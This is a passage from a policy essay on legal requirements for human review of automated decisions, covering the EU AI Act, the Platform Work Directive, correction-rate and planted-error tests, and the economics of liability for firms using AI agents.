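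Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one in five false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if the second checker always agrees with the first, the pair will confirm one in five, the same as one checker alone.

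Under recital 73 of the Act, an automatic log of the two verifications could be sufficient, but a log of two clicks doesn't show whether the second person looked. If EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

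A list is easy to consult, but it can leave out serious cases and include trivial ones. This one covers credit scoring but may not cover the refusal of an ordinary share-dealing account. Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, as long as they don't profile people. Some companies will therefore still have a reason to describe their software as a minor aid to a human, as employers do under New York City's hiring law.

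### Whether review changes outcomes

A results test would require a firm to prove that its reviewers catch errors. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU institutions, already defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls oversight effective if it reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The UK and California tests are closer to a results test than one that requires only a click, but they examine the reviewer's authority and work, and a conscientious reviewer with full authority may still miss most errors.

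The Platform Work Directive contains a mild results test, with no minimum catch rate. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by software have affected workers. If the evaluation finds that decisions infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, which can mean changing the system or switching it off.

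A regulator who wanted a number might start with how often reviewers reverse the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That is fair over many cases, but frequent reversals don't prove that a review is good. Suppose the investment firm's agent is wrong about 20 of 1,000 applicants, and compare three reviewers:

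| Reviewer | Decisions reversed | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every file correctly | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses 20 decisions at random | 20 | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 39.2 on average |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The perfect reviewer and the random one both reverse 2% of decisions, but the random one almost doubles the number of errors. Applicants as a group would be better off with the employee who never opened a file than with the random reviewer.

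A legal target for the correction rate would make it even less useful as a measure. If the firm improved its agent until it was wrong about only two applicants in 1,000, a 2% target would force the employee to reverse 18 correct decisions. The firm could also meet the target by letting the agent make some obviously bad recommendations for the employee to correct. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining individual cases alongside correction rates, since a high rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

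Catch rates on planted errors are harder to misread, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. The test should also include sound recommendations, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything. The bigger problem is legal certainty, because a firm whose employee catches 60% of planted errors can't know whether a regulator will accept that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective". A small firm may also need months to collect enough results, and any firm that writes its own test can make it easy.

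Regulators could deal with some of this by supplying the planted cases themselves, so that similar firms face the same test, and by letting small firms pool their results. They could also use the scores to set penalties and order improvements instead of reclassifying past decisions. Otherwise, a bad score in December could cause a year of human decisions to be reclassified as automated, long after most applicants had given up. If a firm can't give its reviewers enough time, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends letting the agent act within preset limits instead of sending the action to an approval queue.

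A more modest version would require evidence that reviewers could change outcomes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes analysing after the fact whether they could, to detect what it calls "fictional human oversight". The law firm DLA Piper warns that review can become "an evidentiary label" when the person has little time, information or practical authority. Collecting this evidence wouldn't involve planting errors, but it also wouldn't identify reviewers who have plenty of time but poor judgement.

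### The same duties with or without approval

Legislators could also make approval irrelevant. The algorithmic trading rules already come close on ESMA's reading, because a firm must test its algorithm and set limits even if a trader confirms each order. Similarly, if a decision infringes a worker's rights, Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive requires the platform to correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, pay compensation. This applies whether software made the decision or only supported it.

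The firm then gains nothing from a person's approval, whether they reviewed the action carefully or just clicked, so it might reasonably stop paying for careful review. In principle, liability gives it another reason to review, because mistakes cost money. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how many people bring claims.

Suppose careful review costs €8 per application and catches 16 of the agent's 20 wrongful refusals among 1,000 applications. The firm then spends €8,000, or €500 for each wrongful refusal caught. If a successful claim costs the firm €2,000, review pays for itself only when at least a quarter of wrongly refused applicants would have claimed. Cigna expected 5% of its patients to appeal. At that rate, each refusal caught saves the firm an average of €100, so it is cheaper to skip the review and pay the few applicants who claim.

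Legislators can change this calculation. Written reasons help people recognise a mistake, access to the firm's records helps them prove it, and a regulator can fine the firm for errors that no victim reported. The regulator could also reduce the fine if the firm proves that its reviewers catch most errors planted to test them, which would reward effective review rather than approval alone. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made claims easier by adjusting court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did, but the European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor.

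The law should also place liability mainly on the company that sets the reviewers' schedule and chooses the software. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that include humans basically as rubber stamps. If those humans are personally liable, the company has another reason to employ them, because it can pass on the blame as well as the task.

### Do approval rules hold agents back needlessly?

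Some critics make the opposite objection to human approval, that laws written around it make firms pay for a slow and unreliable check when software could do better. Anthropic's test partly supports this view, since a second AI model stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Delay can also hurt people. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has assaulted them. As worded, article 10(5) prevents the app from suspending the driver's account until a human decides. A large platform can keep someone on call, but a small one may struggle to.

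This criticism is persuasive for frequent actions that software can check against a clear standard, but contract law and the trading rules already allow those actions without a person approving each one. Even the AI Act makes oversight proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context. The requirement for human review applies mainly to decisions about people, where a test of dangerous commands is much less relevant.

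For emergencies, a better rule might let software suspend an account immediately. The suspension would lapse after 24 hours unless a person examined the case and renewed it. If the report proved false, the platform should have to pay the driver for the lost income. Article 10(5) doesn't seem to allow automatic suspensions, even temporary ones.

### Comparing the alternatives

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the examples above, since nobody has tested these approaches against each other.

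| What the law tests | How a firm could avoid it | Certainty for the firm | Cost | Protection for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do alone | Have staff copy the agent's recommendations by hand | High if the law counts only existing tools and permissions, low if it counts possible ones | Low, mostly a record of permissions | Weak on its own, because it ignores how serious the action is |
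| What is at stake | Describe the use as minor, or hire someone to click | High for listed uses, lower at the edges | Moderate, because only some decisions need a person | Good for listed decisions if the person really decides, poor for serious ones left off the list |
| Whether review changes outcomes | Plant easy errors or reverse harmless cases | Low until regulators set standards | High, especially for small firms | Good on average, but no help to someone whose case the reviewer missed |
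| Nothing about approval, because the duties always apply | Hard to avoid by adding a person | High about whether the duties apply, lower about the damages | Moderate, but it also falls on firms whose software does little | Good if people learn of errors and can claim, weak if they can't |

The investment firm's competitor, which spends three seconds on each application, would gain less from its employee's clicks under any of these approaches than under a test that accepts every approval. Of these approaches, a pure stakes test would help it most, because it could still present the employee as the person who decided. Duties that apply whether or not a person made the decision would remove that benefit most reliably. They would also be easier to enforce than a results test, because a regulator could ask the firm to explain or correct a refusal without first finding out what the employee did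 in those three seconds.

A law can also combine these approaches. The Platform Work Directive selects decisions by their stakes, gives workers rights whether or not a person took part, and requires platforms to evaluate the effects. A similar law for account applications could require the investment firm and its competitor to give reasons for every refusal and correct mistakes. A regulator would then need to test reviewers only at firms where complaints or sampled files suggested a problem. The redesigned firm could leave its 12 clear acceptances to the agent and have the employee spend the afternoon on the eight difficult files, without taking on duties that its competitor does not have.
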